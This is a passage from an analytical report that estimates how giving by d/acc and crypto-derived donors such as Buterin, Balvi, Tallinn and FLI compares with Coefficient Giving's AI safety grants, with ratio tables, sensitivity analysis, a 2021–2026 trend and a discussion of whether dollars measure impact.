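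Most of the middle values are close to the midpoint by convention. Tallinn's middle value assumes that half his giving comes from crypto. FLI has no higher value because nothing suggests that its grants will rise again. Coefficient's low value assumes that part of the billion goes to other risks. Its high value assumes that the billion excludes AI policy grants, and that including them would raise it by the same proportion as the 2025 difference between $351 million and $409 million. The low value for the other funders excludes every known overlap, while the high value excludes none.

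### The ratios

When a donor moves to the d/acc or crypto side, the same money has to leave the AI safety side. The ratio is therefore

*R* = *N* / (*D* − *M*)

*N* is the money on the d/acc or crypto side, *D* is the AI safety total, and *M* is the part of *N* that *D* also includes. With Tallinn's funding split in half, *N* for crypto-derived money is 9 + 20 + 3 + 27 + 22 = $81 million. *D* is 1,000 + 412 = $1,412 million, and *M* is Tallinn's $22 million, so the ratio *R* = *N* / (*D* − *M*) is 81 / 1,390, or 5.8 per cent. *M* is zero for FLI, which isn't among the funders in *D*, and when the comparison is with Coefficient alone.

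| What counts, 2026 | Amount (low to high) | Against Coefficient alone | Against all large AI safety funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/acc donors | $32 million ($7–58 million) | 3.2% (0.6–7.3%) | 2.3% (0.4–5.6%) |
| All crypto-derived money | $81 million ($14–129 million) | 8.1% (1.2–16%) | 5.8% (0.8–13%) |
| All defensive grants, without AI safety research | $247 million ($107–403 million) | 21% (9–33%) | 15% (6–23%) |
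| All defensive grants, with AI safety research | $727 million ($554–913 million) | 63% (48–75%) | 43% (32–53%) |

In the rows for d/acc donors and crypto-derived money, the lowest ratio is the lowest amount divided by the highest AI safety total, and the highest ratio is the highest amount divided by the lowest total. Either extreme would require every error to shift the ratio in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a fairer range combines the distances *d* that each input moves the ratio from its middle value, as √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + …). For d/acc donors against all large funders, this gives 0.8 to 3.8 per cent instead of 0.4 to 5.6 per cent.

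The AI safety total in those two rows excludes the OpenAI Foundation. Adding Manifund's guess of $250 million for the foundation's resilience programme would lower the d/acc ratio from 2.3 to 1.9 per cent and the crypto ratio from 5.8 to 4.9 per cent.

### Why defensive grants give a share of the field

The rows for defensive grants measure something different from the other rows, because Coefficient's biosecurity grants make up about $150 million of the $247 million they count, or 61 per cent. Another $32 million comes from d/acc donors, and the remaining $65 million comes from the OpenAI Foundation's biological and cyber work, if its unpublished grants match the equal split assumed earlier.

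The low value applies if a third of Coefficient's biosecurity money pays for policy and training and the OpenAI Foundation's grants are delayed until 2027. The high value applies if Coefficient kept granting at the same pace after September, which would bring its biosecurity grants to about $220 million for the year.

AI safety research adds far more. Technical research made up 45 per cent of Coefficient's AI money in 2025, and the same share of $1 billion would be $447 million. The OpenAI Foundation's model safety work adds another $33 million, bringing the total to $727 million, of which Coefficient pays 82 per cent. This total is somewhat low because Longview and the other funders also support such research.

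The denominators for defensive grants include biosecurity, because dividing these totals by Coefficient's AI budget alone would treat its biosecurity team as a competitor of its AI team. Coefficient's denominator is about $1.15 billion, and the field's is about $1.69 billion, including the other AI safety funders, the OpenAI Foundation and the d/acc donors. Both fix Coefficient's AI total at $1 billion, because changing it would change both the numerator and the denominator. The last column is therefore a share of the whole field. A d/acc supporter could read it as good news, since at least one dollar in seven pays for the kind of protection they want, mostly from people who never use the term d/acc.

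### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows how many percentage points the ratio to all large AI safety funders changes as each input in turn goes from its low to its high value while the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | d/acc donors | All crypto-derived money |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn's crypto-derived giving | none | 3.4 |
| Balvi and Kanro | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Coefficient, AI only | 0.6 | 1.7 |
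| FLI grants | none | 1.4 |
| Other large AI safety funders | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Gitcoin, defensive share | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Buterin directly | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Balvi and Kanro affect the d/acc ratio more than all the other inputs combined. Even an exact figure for Buterin's personal budget, the number people usually start from, would barely change the ratio.

For crypto-derived money, the largest uncertainty is how Tallinn made his fortune, which no grant database can settle. Whether to count AI safety research as defensive has a larger effect, since including it raises defensive grants' share of the field from 15 to 43 per cent.

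Uncounted gifts from d/acc donors could still change the ratio. They would have to total $68 million to bring d/acc giving to a tenth of Coefficient's AI giving, and about $968 million to match it.

### AI and biosecurity separately

The overall d/acc ratio combines two very different comparisons. Most of the d/acc money is for biosecurity, which Coefficient Giving funds much less than AI safety. Coefficient committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and over $150 million in 2026 up to September. If Balvi and Kanro gave $20 million a year, their giving equalled two-thirds of Coefficient's biosecurity funding in 2024, 31 per cent in 2025 and at most 13 per cent in 2026. At $40 million a year, they would have given more than Coefficient in 2024.

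The two funds' spending rate is a guess, so the true percentages could be close to zero. Still, biosecurity is the one area where d/acc donors might recently have given as much as effective-altruist donors.

When only AI funding is counted, almost all the crypto-derived money comes from FLI and Tallinn. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classified the 89 organisations that SFF recommended that year from their websites, and estimated that 86 per cent of the money went to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity. Applying the AI share to Tallinn's $34.1 million for 2026 gives $29 million, or $39 million with his Lightcone gift. Adding FLI's $27 million brings the total to about $66 million, or 6.6 per cent of Coefficient's AI giving. Counting only half of Tallinn's money lowers the ratio to 4.7 per cent. Both percentages are slightly high, because some of FLI's grants are unrelated to AI.

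### How the ratio has changed

With the same middle values for Balvi, Kanro and Gitcoin, the estimate for d/acc giving in 2025 is about $24 million. That is 7 per cent of Coefficient's $351 million, compared with 3 per cent in 2026. Crypto-derived money was equal to 19 per cent of Coefficient's AI giving in 2025 and 8 per cent in 2026. Both ratios fell because Coefficient's AI giving nearly tripled, while estimated giving on the crypto side did not shrink.

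Incomplete data can easily hide such a change. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) used a rough estimate for the current year and concluded that effective-altruist grantmaking had been falling steadily since 2022. Data added later changed some of its conclusions. Coefficient Giving then reported that its total giving had grown by more than 50 per cent in 2025. Someone comparing years with incomplete data could make the same mistake about either group of donors.

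The comparison was very different in 2021. Open Philanthropy's grants for risks from advanced AI came to $64.1 million that year, according to the Metaculus forecasting question *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area of Potential* (2021). Buterin's Shiba Inu gift to FLI was worth $665 million that year, about ten times as much. The gift was also larger than the total Open Philanthropy recommended across its main areas, which the organization put at over $400 million.

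But the gift was a one-time sum that can pay for many years of work, while Open Philanthropy's grants were a yearly flow. FLI spent $16.1 million in 2021, according to ProPublica, a quarter of what Open Philanthropy granted for AI. Two other crypto gifts, worth $19.6 million together, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that year. Adding them to FLI's spending brings the crypto-derived total to 56 per cent of Open Philanthropy's figure.

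FLI's $372.7 million in grants for 2022 isn't a normal year's funding either, since at least half of it only moved to related organisations. Its *Statements of Financial Position* shows that net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million that year.

The FTX Future Fund was the large crypto funder that gave quickly. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, it planned to deploy at least $100 million in 2022 and said it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI and $30 million for biorisk and recovery from catastrophe. Its AI grants had reached about $32 million by August, which is half of Open Philanthropy's 2021 total for AI and 70 per cent of the 2023 total, the nearest years with comparable figures.

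| Year | Crypto-derived money | Amount | Open Philanthropy or Coefficient, AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Shiba Inu gift to FLI, as a stock | $665 million | $64 million | 10 times |
| 2021 | FLI's spending and gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $36 million | $64 million | 56% |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund, AI grants to August | $32 million | $46–64 million, from 2023 and 2021 | 50–70% |
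| 2025 | Middle estimate | $68 million | $351 million | 19% |
| 2026 | Middle estimate | $81 million | $1,000 million | 8% |

The rows aren't fully comparable because the 2021 and 2022 figures leave out Balvi, Tallinn and FLI's other giving. Including them would raise the early ratios and make the decline steeper.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, so the gift can be compared with annual funding by estimating a yearly payout. About $391 million of the gift remained after its early losses. A foundation that pays out 5 per cent a year would give about $20 million from that sum, which isn't far from FLI's $26.7 million in 2025. At the same rate, a donor would need an endowment of $20 billion to give as much each year as Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Another gift like the one in 2021 would therefore hardly change the yearly comparison.

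### Whether dollars are the right measure

One reasonable argument that the ratio understates the importance of d/acc is that small early grants can matter more than their size suggests, because they let someone find out whether an idea works. The grantmaking.ai programme gave $1 million to 33 projects in 2026, about $30,000 each. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution would have paid for more than 5,000 such awards, and it seems unlikely that they would all have been less useful than the last few million dollars for Resolution.

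This supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to, because the AI safety side also makes many small grants. BlueDot Impact made about 1,250 grants in 2026 up to 1 November, according to Manifund, compared with 88 on Coefficient's two public lists. The number of grants is a poor measure of funding size, since it would make BlueDot 14 times as large as Coefficient, one of its main funders.

A better version of the argument is about diminishing returns. Suppose the benefit of money in each field rises with the logarithm of the total spent there. The benefit of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to that total, so a dollar added to $32 million of d/acc funding does about 44 times as much good as a dollar added to $1,412 million of AI safety funding. This assumes the two fields have equally good projects at every level of spending, which nobody has shown. The argument is also about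 where the next dollar should go, so it gives a reason to fund d/acc but doesn't make the current gap smaller.

The objection that the ratio leaves out unpaid labour is harder to dismiss. Much of d/acc is open-source software, and people who write it in their spare time don't appear in lists of grants. If a full-time year of such work is worth $150,000, about 210 full-time volunteers would match what all d/acc donors give on the middle estimate, doubling the ratio to Coefficient. That many volunteers is quite plausible for a movement connected to Ethereum, though many of its programmers are paid. Closing the whole gap would take about 6,500, which isn't plausible. Many people also work on AI safety unpaid or for less than they could earn elsewhere, so a full count would add something to both sides.

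Rising costs affect the comparison over time. Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for more computing power and for higher salaries to compete for talented people, so some of its extra money goes to paying the same people more. If a typical project cost a quarter more than in 2025, the $1 billion for 2026 would buy what $800 million bought a year earlier. Coefficient also says that the main limit on its impact is staff time, not money, so its funding could easily grow faster than its results.

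Some grants do more good in combination. A system that detects an outbreak early helps much more if clean air and vaccines are ready, so the credit can't be divided between the donor who paid for the detector and the one who paid for the filters. Buterin made a similar point when he founded Balvi, writing in *Vitalik creates $100m org to fund covid science and relief* that its riskier projects would complement CryptoRelief's existing work.

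Matching offers cause a related problem. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million for the prize for inspections between AI companies, and another $5 million in matching funds, at one dollar for every two from other funders. If others gave $10 million because of the offer, a table of dollars would list them as the source of half the $20 million prize, even though he started it.

Even with these limits, no other measure is better for comparing size. Counts of grants depend on how funders divide their money, staff numbers are missing for most d/acc donors, and results take years to appear. Dollars are at least the same unit for both groups. Coefficient calls its own dollar figures "a proxy" for finding good opportunities, and says it puts impact first when the two conflict. The ratios also seem best read as a proxy. A ratio of 3 per cent is good evidence that d/acc donors fund far fewer people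 and projects than Coefficient does, but weak evidence about how much safer either makes the world.
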